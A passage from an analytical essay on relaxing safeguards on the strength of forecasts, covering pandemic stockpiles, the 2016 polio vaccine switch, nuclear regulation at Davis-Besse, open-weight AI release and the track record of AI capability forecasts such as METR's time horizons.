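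Officials planned to make up the difference by buying more. Before the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the strategy was to hold enough to respond at once to a reasonable worst-case influenza pandemic, according to Supply Chain Coordination Limited's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Programme (PIPP) Just in Time (JIT) Lessons Learned* (2020). By 2020 officials were relying partly on "just-in-time" contracts, under which suppliers would deliver equipment shortly before hospitals needed it. Hallett reports that officials considered this more cost-effective than storing a larger stockpile. They checked every six months that the suppliers could deliver, and activated the contracts on 31 January 2020. The suppliers could not deliver because global demand had surged and countries were restricting exports.

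The six-monthly checks could not have revealed this weakness. A supplier can honestly confirm that it has the capacity to fill an order, but in a pandemic all its other customers want their orders filled too, so the safeguard becomes impossible to buy just when it is needed. Operators at Lake Mendocino face a similar problem, because they can't safely release water once the river is in flood. They avoid it by releasing water before the storm, and they usually have several days' notice. British officials had about eleven weeks between the first reports of the new virus and 19 March, when government analysts found that England would use up its aprons and some types of mask in less than two weeks. But buying an item for the stockpile typically took twelve months even in normal times.

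| Part of restoration time | Lake Mendocino | England's protective equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Forecasters issue a new river forecast at least once a day | The health secretary first learned the stockpile's condition in detail in February 2020 |
| Deciding | Operators already have authority to release water | Officials took eight months to act on advice to buy gowns |
| Rebuilding | Two days to release the water | Typically twelve months to buy an item |
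| Taking effect | One to three days for the water to pass Guerneville | Staff had to fetch pallets from one warehouse and break them down for delivery |

With the gowns, almost all of the delay was in deciding to buy them, and that delay was avoidable. In June 2019, expert advisers recommended buying 20 million. The board responsible discussed the advice in October, and buying began in February 2020, with delivery later that month. If officials had ordered in the summer, they would have bought in a calm market.

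The government defends its record by saying it had prepared for a severe pandemic. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes the country as "well prepared", with supplies for an influenza pandemic in which half the population fell ill. But the planners had assumed a 15-week wave and meant the equipment only for hospitals treating patients with symptoms. COVID-19's first wave lasted about six months, people without symptoms spread the virus, and care homes also needed protection. According to a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the stockpile was meant to supplement ordinary buying, so the plan assumed that ordinary buying would continue.

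The assumption about influenza explains part of the shortage, but not the masks that expired through neglect, which would have been just as useless against influenza. Cost was the reason for relying on contracts. A forecast of low risk seems to have played no part, because from 2005 the government's own risk register had ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency risk.

### Would a bigger stockpile have been worth it?

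The National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) reports that the stockpile held 400 million items of protective equipment in January 2020, and that the government bought 32 billion items from February to July. No sensible government would have stored 32 billion items for years. But because officials had been caught without a safeguard, they also bought far more than they needed. Hallett finds that the four governments of the UK spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it.

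The head of the National Audit Office, quoted by Healthcare Leader, put the cost of higher prices alone at around £10 billion, a figure that presumably overlaps with Hallett's. Suppose that the £325 million by which the stockpile shrank had all been protective equipment. Most of it keeps for five years, so replacing it would cost £65 million a year. If having it would have saved a tenth of the £10 billion, the break-even risk is roughly £65 million ÷ £1 billion, or 6.5 per cent a year. The world had five respiratory pandemics between 1918 and 2020 (in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020), or about 5 per cent a year, so on money alone the cut was a reasonable bet.

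The calculation leaves out the nurses and care workers who caught the virus because they had no mask. It also assumes that the government throws the stock away when it expires. Hospitals could instead use the older items and replace them with new ones. NHS trusts in England ordered £146 million of protective equipment in 2019, so they could probably have absorbed much of the £65 million. The extra cost would then be mainly storage and administration. Britain now plans to rotate its stock this way, but Hallett reports that some improvements may not be in place until 2030. In April 2025, gloves still took a year to arrive after officials ordered them.

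### France and the United States

France had cut its stockpile further. In 2009 the state held 1.7 billion masks, including 723 million of the high-grade FFP2 type. At the start of the epidemic it had 150 million surgical masks. In 2013 the government had made employers responsible for stocking masks for their own workers. This shifted the cost to employers and wasn't based on a forecast that pandemics had become less likely. Such a shift can be sensible, but somebody has to check that employers buy the masks. If employers wait until an epidemic starts to order them, the country has many small buyers competing for the same supplies instead of one large stockpile.

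The American stockpile began as a defence against chemical, biological and nuclear attack, and later expanded to cover natural disasters and epidemics. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) found that the stockpile's funding had not kept up with the extra work. The last plan before the pandemic, for 2017 and 2018, listed contracts for threats such as anthrax, smallpox and influenza, but did not specifically include protective equipment.

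The stockpile's managers tended to buy less of anything they could normally get on the open market. This is a good rule for most emergencies. The government has to store smallpox vaccine because shops don't sell it. It can buy masks from suppliers elsewhere after a local disaster, but the rule fails when the emergency happens everywhere at once.

In August 2019, US federal and state agencies rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. They found that manufacturers could not meet demand and that other countries would keep supplies for their own citizens. The health department issued its report on the exercise in January 2020, the month the United States reported its first COVID-19 cases.

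The stockpile's staff needed only two weeks, from 11 to 24 March, to send out 90 percent of the supplies that were useful against COVID-19, including about 12 million N95 masks, 30 million other masks and 5 million gowns. They then had almost nothing left to send, and hospitals that kept only small stocks of their own were buying equipment from paint stores and beauty salons. Restocking depended on foreign factories that other countries were also trying to buy from. A limited budget and a planning assumption about which threats mattered had kept the American stock low. The auditors don't describe a forecast that the danger had receded.

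A government can make a stockpile of this kind pass the test in two ways. It can hold enough to last until new stock arrives from suppliers who could still deliver in a pandemic, or it can shorten the wait by paying domestic factories every year to stay ready. Better forecasting would help less, because nobody has shown that they can predict a pandemic a year ahead.

### Safeguards that cannot be restored

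Some stand-downs have no restoration time because nobody can undo them. The clearest examples in AI involve a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A developer that keeps the weights on its servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it loses those controls. Commey (2026) models this choice mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, noting that nobody can recall copied weights and assuming that skilled users can remove the built-in safeguards. The developer can delete its download page in a minute, but that doesn't remove existing copies.

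A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them later, so no forecast extends far enough to cover the whole time the safeguard will be gone. Before publishing, the developer therefore needs good reason to think the model will stay acceptably safe for as long as anyone might use it, including after people retrain it or connect it to tools that don't exist yet. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later, so waiting also has option value if it expects to learn more.

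Developers may still have reason to publish. Commey points out that keeping weights private delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights or build an equivalent, while a small hospital trying to secure its computers has to wait. In Commey's baseline, well-funded adversaries take 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and defenders take 1.43. The share of each group still without one after t years is e^(−t/T), where T is the group's average wait in years. After a year that is 39 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders, so publishing at the start would have helped a larger share of the defenders.

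These waiting times are illustrative, and Commey doesn't claim they settle the question. Petty criminals, for example, may have almost no chance of getting a substitute, so publication would give nearly all of them something new. Commey finds that any of four policies, from tight control to publication with few restrictions, can be best depending on the numbers assumed.

One compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This works if they have their protection in place before publication and before adversaries get a substitute. If defenders need six months on average, and Commey's figure holds for adversaries, a six-month head start succeeds about 52 per cent of the time. A full year raises that only to 64 per cent, because adversaries are also getting substitutes in the meantime. Publication is still permanent, so the developer has to be ready to call it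 off if the defenders are late.

A safeguard against theft can pass this test and still be unsafe to stand down. Suppose a developer relaxes the security around its weights because it expects no serious attack this year, and it could bring back the guards and access controls within weeks. If a thief copies the weights during those weeks, restoring the security protects only against later thefts. The developer cannot get the first copy back and may not even know it exists. For this kind of safeguard, the forecast has to justify the risk of theft on every day that the protection is down, however quickly the developer could restore it.

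## Setting conditions in advance and holding to them

The fifth check is whether the people standing a safeguard down have written out what result would make them bring it back, and whether somebody is looking for that result. A complete plan includes this failure criterion and the conditions that must hold before they stand the safeguard down. Both are easier to agree on beforehand, when nobody's reputation depends on the answer.

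### Waiting 42 days

The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over 42 days after the last patient's burial or second negative test. People who catch Ebola fall ill within about 21 days, so this rule allows two full incubation periods. It requires no model, and everybody knows in advance that one new case restarts the count.

The rule worked well in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2020. Officials expected to declare the end of an epidemic in the east of the country on 12 April, but on 10 April they confirmed a new case in the city of Beni. The response teams were still in place, and the outbreak ended in June.

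A period without reported cases is weak evidence that an outbreak has ended if the health service misses many cases. Suppose an undetected chain of infection passes from one person to the next every two weeks, so three people fall ill in 42 days. A health service that recognises 90 per cent of cases would miss all three only 0.1 per cent of the time, but one that recognises 30 per cent would miss all three 34 per cent of the time. The real chances of missing all three are higher, because villagers who hide one patient will probably hide the next.

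The 42-day rule is based on Ebola's incubation period, so it also doesn't account for the virus's ability to survive for months in people who have recovered. Liberia completed its 42 days in May 2015, and a teenager there died of Ebola seven weeks later. Because the virus can persist this way, WHO asks countries to keep up heightened surveillance for another 90 days.

Polio is much harder to watch for. Type 2 poliovirus, one of three types, paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the unprotected people it infects, and people who aren't paralysed can spread it without knowing they are infected. Even after 6,000 such infections, there is a 5 per cent chance that nobody has been paralysed.

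### Why officials withdrew a polio vaccine

Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. It is cheap and easy to give, and it protects the gut, so vaccinated children spread less virus. But the weakened virus can mutate and recover its strength. Occasionally it paralyses a vaccinated child or a close contact, and where many children are unvaccinated, it can spread and start an outbreak. Blake, Pons-Salort and colleagues (2018), in *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine*, put the risk at one or two cases of direct paralysis per million people vaccinated and about one outbreak per 500 million.

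Doctors reported the last natural case of wild type 2 polio in 1999, and an international commission certified its eradication in 2015. But the type 2 part of the vaccine was causing more than 90 per cent of the paralysis in vaccine-derived outbreaks. By the break-even calculation, it was now doing children more harm than good, because the wild virus it protected them against no longer existed.

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of WHO and other health bodies, organised what it called "the switch". Within two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type oral vaccine with one that covered only types 1 and 3 (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*). They moved together because any country that kept using the old vaccine could have exported type 2 virus to neighbours whose children were losing their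 protection against it.

GPEI planned two replacement safeguards. Countries that had relied on oral vaccine would give children at least one dose of injected vaccine, which contains killed virus and so cannot cause polio. Injected vaccine protects the child from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus spreading. GPEI would also keep a stockpile of type 2 oral vaccine for outbreaks. Using the stockpile was risky, because a campaign that stopped one outbreak could start another among children born since the switch. Health workers therefore had to end any outbreak quickly, in the first two or three years after the switch, while most children were still immune.

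### What the models assumed

The Institute for Disease Modeling, one of GPEI's several modelling groups, expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer in each year after that. Molodecky and Sutter found that vaccine used before the switch caused about that many. GPEI sized its stockpile on that expectation, and cut its original plan for 750 million doses to 519 million. The planners had not allowed for outbreaks that health workers failed to stop, or for new outbreaks caused by the stockpiled vaccine.

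Thompson and Kalkowska (2020), in *Reflections on Modeling Poliovirus Transmission and the Polio Eradication Endgame*, compared their group's forecasts with events. They had expected fewer vaccine-derived outbreaks than occurred. They attribute this mainly to their assumption that countries would run enough vaccination campaigns before the switch to prevent outbreaks, and would respond to any that occurred with fast, large campaigns. Some countries did, but Pakistan and Afghanistan ran fewer campaigns before the switch than the modellers had recommended, and some outbreak campaigns elsewhere were late, small and poorly run.

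The modellers had stated these conditions as recommendations, suggested that GPEI consider delaying the switch by a year, and advised it to prepare in case it had to bring the vaccine back. But a forecast that assumes everyone will follow the plan has the same weakness as the Indian committee's, which assumed people would keep up their precautions. GPEI also needed a forecast of what would happen if Nigeria or Congo responded slowly. Thompson and Kalkowska accept this criticism, and now try to model what countries are likely to do instead of what they ought to do.

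They also observed that decision-makers with several models can choose the one that supports the policy they prefer and cite the limitations of the others. GPEI could have prevented this by stating, before it saw the results, how it would decide if the models disagreed.

### Conditions that did not stop anything

GPEI's strategic plan for 2013–2018 set conditions for the switch, and its advisers later added more. Molodecky and Sutter compared these conditions with what happened.

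| Condition | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus certified as eradicated | Met | A commission certified this in September 2015 |
| Enough of the new two-type vaccine | Met | No country ran short |
| No persistent vaccine-derived type 2 outbreak | Not met | Nigeria reported an outbreak in Borno on 28 April 2016 |
| Surveillance able to find outbreaks | Not met | Seven outbreaks were spreading undetected |
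| Injected vaccine in every country that used oral vaccine | Not met | 49 countries had none, because of delays or shortages |
| A sufficient stockpile of type 2 oral vaccine | Not met | GPEI had 519 million doses of a planned 750 million |
| Capacity to respond to outbreaks | Not met | Countries could not carry out the planned number of campaigns |
| Old vaccine destroyed within three months | Not met | Several countries still had some after that |
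| Routine vaccination up by 10 per cent a year in the highest-risk countries | Not met | The target was too ambitious |

The table makes GPEI look more reckless than it was. Molodecky and Sutter proposed a standard where the plan gave none, and had a panel of polio experts review it. Nobody could have known about the undetected outbreaks at the time. One in the Philippines probably began in 2014, but laboratories didn't find it until June 2019, when the virus had 64 mutations in the stretch of genes they use to estimate its age. The table also conflicts with Molodecky and Sutter's main text, which calls the condition on persistent outbreaks "largely met".

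Under that condition, GPEI would delay the switch until at least April 2017 if laboratories found a persistent outbreak between March and September 2015. The plan included no instructions for an outbreak found between October 2015 and the switch, so the report from Borno did not change the date.

GPEI has less excuse for going ahead with the switch without enough injected vaccine. It had made this vaccine a condition of the switch, and by 2015 it was clear there would not be enough. At the time of the switch, GPEI had secured 233 million doses, 208 million fewer than it needed. Countries it considered low-risk had to wait for the vaccine, including Angola and Ghana, which later had 141 and 33 cases in large outbreaks.

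Thompson and Kalkowska think the injected vaccine should never have been a condition, because it was expensive and would not stop outbreaks. Egypt's experience supports both sides, since the vaccine protected children there but did not stop the virus. More than 95 per cent of Egyptian children received their routine vaccines, including the injected one, and when type 2 virus reached the country in 2020, it circulated for about two years without paralysing anyone. If GPEI had come to agree with Thompson and Kalkowska, it could have dropped the condition openly and explained why.

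Hurrying to meet a condition can also do harm. Countries were supposed to raise immunity to type 2 polio before the switch. Congo had run no type 2 campaigns for nearly a year, then held two national ones in March and April 2016. The campaigns left too many children unprotected, and the vaccine they used started outbreaks that laboratories detected about a year later.

### The outcome

By spring 2024, vaccine-derived type 2 virus had reached 53 countries and paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 of them, and GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion on outbreak response. Between January 2010 and April 2016, similar outbreaks paralysed 318 children in 15 countries. Molodecky and Sutter call this a tenfold increase, but the later period was longer, so the yearly rate rose about eightfold.

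| Year after the switch | Children paralysed | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 84 | 7 |
| Fourth | 544 | 21 |
| Fifth | More than 1,000 | 24 |
| Sixth | 758 | 20 |
| Seventh | 601 | 20 |

Molodecky and Sutter blame weak outbreak response above all. Pakistan and Syria ended their first outbreaks quickly with large, repeated campaigns. Nigeria and Congo did not, and the virus spread to their neighbours. In 2017 GPEI halved both the recommended number of campaigns and the minimum number of people each should target, partly to save vaccine. It used about 110 million doses in each of the third and fourth years, although the fourth had more than six times as many cases. That year, 44 per cent of detections came from places that waited more than three months for their next campaign.

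Some countries delayed because a more stable type 2 vaccine was coming and officials had heard that the existing one was dangerous. The new vaccine became available in 2021, and by May 2024 it had started at least 15 outbreaks of its own, which paralysed 94 children. COVID-19 also slowed laboratories and campaigns, but cases were already rising steeply in 2019.

GPEI could not easily reverse the switch. Manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine in bulk because new containment rules restricted access to the virus. Restoring the vaccine had therefore become slower before anyone knew whether the switch had worked.

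Molodecky and Sutter helped to design the plan, so they may prefer to blame the response. GPEI describes them as external evaluators, but Sutter had been responsible for withdrawal policy at WHO, and Molodecky's modelling had informed the decision. The contrast between Pakistan and Nigeria supports their explanation, since both countries followed the same global plan. But the ability to respond was a condition of the switch, so if Nigeria and Congo were unlikely to meet it, the decision to go ahead was also at fault.

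### From success to failure

The first assessments were favourable. Blake and colleagues examined stool samples from 112 countries, collected up to August 2017 from children with sudden limb weakness. Most of these children did not have polio, so their samples showed how widely the vaccine virus was circulating. The share containing type 2 vaccine virus fell from 3.9 per cent in March 2016 to 0.16 per cent in June. Outbreaks had paralysed 36 children, 27 of them in Syria. Blake and colleagues concluded that the results supported the strategy, but warned that health workers had to end the remaining outbreaks before many more children grew up without immunity.

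GPEI reported these results in an article titled *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, which also acknowledged that outbreaks in Nigeria, Congo and the Horn of Africa were proving hard to stop. Sutter and Molodecky co-wrote the favourable study, and six years later they called the switch a failure in their evaluation of it.

The 2018 study was not necessarily wrong. It showed that vaccine virus disappears quickly once most countries stop using the vaccine, which is still true, but it could not show whether health workers would end the remaining outbreaks. Because nobody had defined success or failure beforehand, people could mistake the early result for an overall verdict.

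A draft table for the evaluation, GPEI's *Trigger, Prerequisites, Readiness, & Other Important Considerations*, lists "no definition of failure" among the plan's faults. The head of GPEI changed in December 2014 and again in early 2016, so the new leaders inherited a plan with no criteria for when to change course.

The criticism became milder before publication. The April 2024 draft, *Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine (tOPV)* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), called the switch "an unqualified failure" and referred to leaders' "inability or unwillingness" to recognise the problem. The final version, in September, says "the switch was a failure" and mentions only inability. The main figures are the same. The draft table also marked three broken conditions as key to the failure: outbreak response, injected vaccine and leftover stocks. The final version omits these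 labels, which makes it harder to tell which broken conditions mattered most.

The final verdict does not count the vaccine-caused paralysis that the switch prevented. Molodecky and Sutter estimate that the old vaccine directly paralysed 200 to 400 children a year, and Sutter attributes 40 per cent of such cases to type 2. If the switch had prevented all of those, it would have spared 640 to 1,280 children over eight years. Outbreaks at the earlier rate would have paralysed about 400 children in that time, so the switch was followed by roughly 2,900 extra cases. On these figures, it left at least 1,600 more children paralysed than if nothing had changed. The true number is probably higher, because countries kept using type 2 vaccine against outbreaks. But outbreaks might also have become more common without the switch, since GPEI was already cutting back preventive campaigns.

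By the same figures, another year of the old vaccine would have paralysed perhaps 130 to 210 children, counting both direct cases and outbreaks. The switch failed, and about 3,300 cases followed that a successful one would have avoided. Waiting a year would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of failure by about 6 percentage points. But planners in 2015 didn't know how bad failure would be, and a year might not have been enough. Twenty countries had to wait until 2018 for injected vaccine, and nothing suggests that Nigeria or Congo would have become much better at stopping outbreaks by 2017.

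### Advice for the next withdrawal

GPEI also intends to withdraw the oral vaccine against types 1 and 3 eventually. A failure would be more serious, because type 1 paralyses about one in 200 people it infects, ten times the rate for type 2. Molodecky and Sutter recommend that GPEI first wait until there is no wild polio anywhere and no persistent vaccine-derived outbreak, and that it also prove it can end such outbreaks within six months. They think this will take at least five years of maximum effort.

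They also recommend that GPEI:

- define success and failure beforehand, and decide what to do in case of failure;
- commission a separate group of critics to look for faults in the plan;
- withdraw the vaccine region by region, starting where the risk is lowest;
- review progress every three months and reach a final verdict after two years;
- keep buying outbreak vaccine for more than five years, restarting the clock after every outbreak.

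The failure criterion must be chosen carefully. Before the switch, type 2 outbreaks had paralysed fewer than 80 children a year. If GPEI had promised to reconsider when annual cases passed 80, it would have had to do so in 2017, when there were 96. But most of those children were in Syria, where health workers ended the outbreak within months. A limit on how long any outbreak may last would have distinguished Syria from Congo, which reported cases in 70 of the 96 months after the switch. There must also be a response that is still possible when the criterion is met, such as restarting a vaccine that factories have continued to make.

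Going region by region has two drawbacks. Thompson and Kalkowska still want countries to stop together, because those that continue can export vaccine virus to those that have stopped. Starting with the safest regions also produces the least useful evidence, because the Americas and most of Europe had few problems with type 2 outbreaks before or after the switch. Withdrawing there first would test the logistics and limit the damage from a mistake, but an easy withdrawal would be weak evidence that the plan can work in Congo. That evidence has to come from ending Congo's own outbreaks.

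Thompson and Kalkowska also raise the possibility that countries will never reach the standard, in which case they think GPEI should consider controlling polio with vaccines indefinitely. A failure criterion has to allow for this outcome, or officials will be under pressure to declare the conditions met because they cannot imagine an alternative to going ahead.

### A numerical limit on added risk

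The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a written procedure for using a risk model to justify relaxing requirements. For example, a power company might ask to test a valve less often because its model shows that the valve hardly affects safety. The current version of the procedure, Regulatory Guide 1.174, is NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which sets out five principles.

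1. The change complies with existing regulations, unless the company is asking for an exemption.
2. The plant keeps its defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails.
3. The plant keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small.
5. The company monitors the effects of the change.

The guide gives numerical limits for the fourth principle. The main one concerns core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt.

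| Added chance of core damage per reactor per year | NRC's normal response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers the change, usually without a full calculation of the plant's total risk |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers the change if the plant's total risk is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not consider the change |

The limits for a large, early release of radioactivity are ten times stricter. If all 104 American reactors operating in 2004 had used the full allowance of 1 in 100,000, the country could have expected about one extra case of core damage every 1,000 years.

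The NRC also wants to avoid keeping safeguards needlessly, and its policy is to use risk models to remove requirements that are stricter than necessary for safety. It considered allowing companies to remove any measure whose cost outweighed its benefit, provided that the public still had adequate protection. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because the models are uncertain and engineers keep discovering new safety problems. The second and third principles also guard against this uncertainty, since spare layers of protection can still work when the model is wrong. The company asking for the change must also show that its methods and data are good enough.

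### Davis-Besse

The procedure gave little protection at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where acid ate into the reactor's lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) investigates what went wrong.

In spring 2001, engineers at a plant in South Carolina found large cracks in tubes that pass through the reactor lid. That August, the NRC asked the plants most at risk either to inspect their tubes by 31 December or to explain why they could safely wait. An inspection meant shutting the reactor down. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date in mid-February, partly because it estimated that an accident before then was unlikely.

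In March, workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid in water leaking from cracked tubes had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The lining wasn't designed to do that, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the emergency systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant stayed closed for two years.

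NRC had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so it borrowed the guidance for changes to operating licences. Its staff first decided that the plant failed several of the safety factors. GAO could not determine whether or how the plant later met them, because NRC hadn't clearly recorded its reasoning. NRC gave no rationale for the decision until more than a year later, when the hole was already common knowledge.

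GAO's consultants found that NRC had not analysed the uncertainty in its risk estimate. They thought the uncertainty was so large that the estimate was of questionable value. GAO also concluded that the estimate was too low and that it still exceeded the level NRC generally accepted. NRC (2004) called this last statement "not factually correct".

A hypothetical example shows how such a dispute can arise. Suppose cracked tubes raise the chance of core damage by 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the highest increase NRC normally considers. The delay from 31 December to mid-February lasted only about seven weeks, so the added chance over that period is about 1 in 150,000. That could be acceptable if it is counted as the whole year's increase. A rule has to specify in advance how to treat temporary risks, or each side can choose the calculation it prefers.

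The delay probably mattered less than what NRC missed in the years before it. The acid had been corroding the lid for several years, so an inspection in December would have found most of the same damage. NRC's inspectors at the plant had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid, but did not realise what these could mean and did not fully report them. NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. In doing so, it also relaxed a safeguard because of a forecast, and became less likely to find evidence that the forecast was wrong.

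NRC objected that it has to rely on companies for complete and accurate information. That is a reasonable defence of individual inspectors, but it means that a company asking for a delay also supplies much of the evidence for granting it. GAO recommended that NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but NRC replied that it already had enough guidance.

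## How reliable AI capability forecasts have been

At Davis-Besse, the NRC had to rely on its forecast for about seven weeks. AI developers and legislators sometimes want to postpone a safeguard for a year or more because they expect models to stay below some level of ability for that long. Forecasters have made checkable predictions about AI for only a few years and have already made large errors in both directions.

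### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest method is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster plots past test results against time and extends the line. This measures progress only on what the tests cover, and it assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue.

Surveys of AI researchers may be a poor guide to future capabilities because knowing how to build a model is different from knowing how fast the field will move. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) combined the answers of 2,778 researchers and estimated an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. A legislator can't use an estimate that moved 13 years in one year to decide whether a safeguard can wait five years.

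In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for precisely defined events, and the organisers score the forecasts afterwards. Many tournaments include superforecasters, people who have done unusually well on earlier questions about politics and economics. Tournaments produce the kind of record that the second check requires, but only for near-term events whose outcomes are already known.

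Scenario models describe how parts of AI development affect each other, such as how much AI speeds up AI research, and calculate or narrate what follows. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. These models can include changes that no past trend would reveal, but their forecast dates depend on many guesses.

Trend forecasts and scenario models share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's time horizons the best available measurements "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A flaw in those measurements would affect both kinds of forecast.

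### METR's time horizon

METR is a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model takes. (It has nothing to do with the forecast horizon.)

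METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50 per cent.

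GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that it had a 50 per cent chance of completing. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, reports that it had an 80 per cent chance on 25-minute tasks. A logistic curve fitted to those two points, using the logarithm of task length, gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance on a task that takes an expert an eight-hour working day. A two-hour time horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will fail at a dangerous eight-hour task.

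Retrying a task helps less than you would expect from the curve. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A criminal who makes ten attempts therefore gains only on the tasks with mixed results.

METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do anybody's job for a day, because the tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can mark them. The human completion times also come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the project. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of paid work.

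From 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. *metr time horizons now 10x year* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released from 2024 on. In one of its three projections, growth slows to the earlier rate by the end of 2026. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* gave the doubling time as four months.

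The difference matters a lot to somebody planning a safeguard. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 5 hours, and a safeguard that takes 18 months to build is needed once models reach 160 hours, about a working month. Reaching 160 hours takes five doublings.

| Doubling time | Time until the safeguard is needed | How long the developer can wait before starting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 months | 17 months |
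| 4 months | 20 months | 2 months |
| 3.5 months | 17.5 months | Already half a month late |

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

In a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR also reported that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The most basic reason is that METR had been running out of tasks that the best models fail. Since May it had marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks.

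Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Many of the human completion times for long tasks were estimates, because paying experts to spend days on each task is slow and expensive.

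Cotra also doubts that very long tasks form a natural category. A team can divide a year-long software project into many smaller jobs, whereas four people can't usefully split an hour of debugging. Once models reliably finish jobs of a week or two, a group of them might manage much longer projects, and a time horizon in hours would no longer mean much.

METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, which are harder to score because a person has to judge whether a research idea is good, while a computer can check whether a program runs. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

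An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The time horizons themselves could still be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, the estimated date when a model reaches a given level could therefore be off by about five months. That error is tolerable for a safeguard that takes weeks to build, but not for one that has to be ready on a particular date.

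In the second check, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) goes further and argues that no existing scale can show whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling, because one more point on a scale never means a fixed amount of improvement. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust arguments about the shape of a curve. But a developer deciding on a safeguard against hacking doesn't need a general scale if it can predict when models will be able to break into a bank.

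Critics also question whether results on tidy tasks apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths implied by extrapolating METR's measure with those OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at the recent rate, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Both sets of figures may be accurate, since they describe different work, so anyone using either has to decide which kind of work the dangerous task resembles.

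### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, which asked participants, among other things, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The institute's 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance of this by 2025 and experts gave 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

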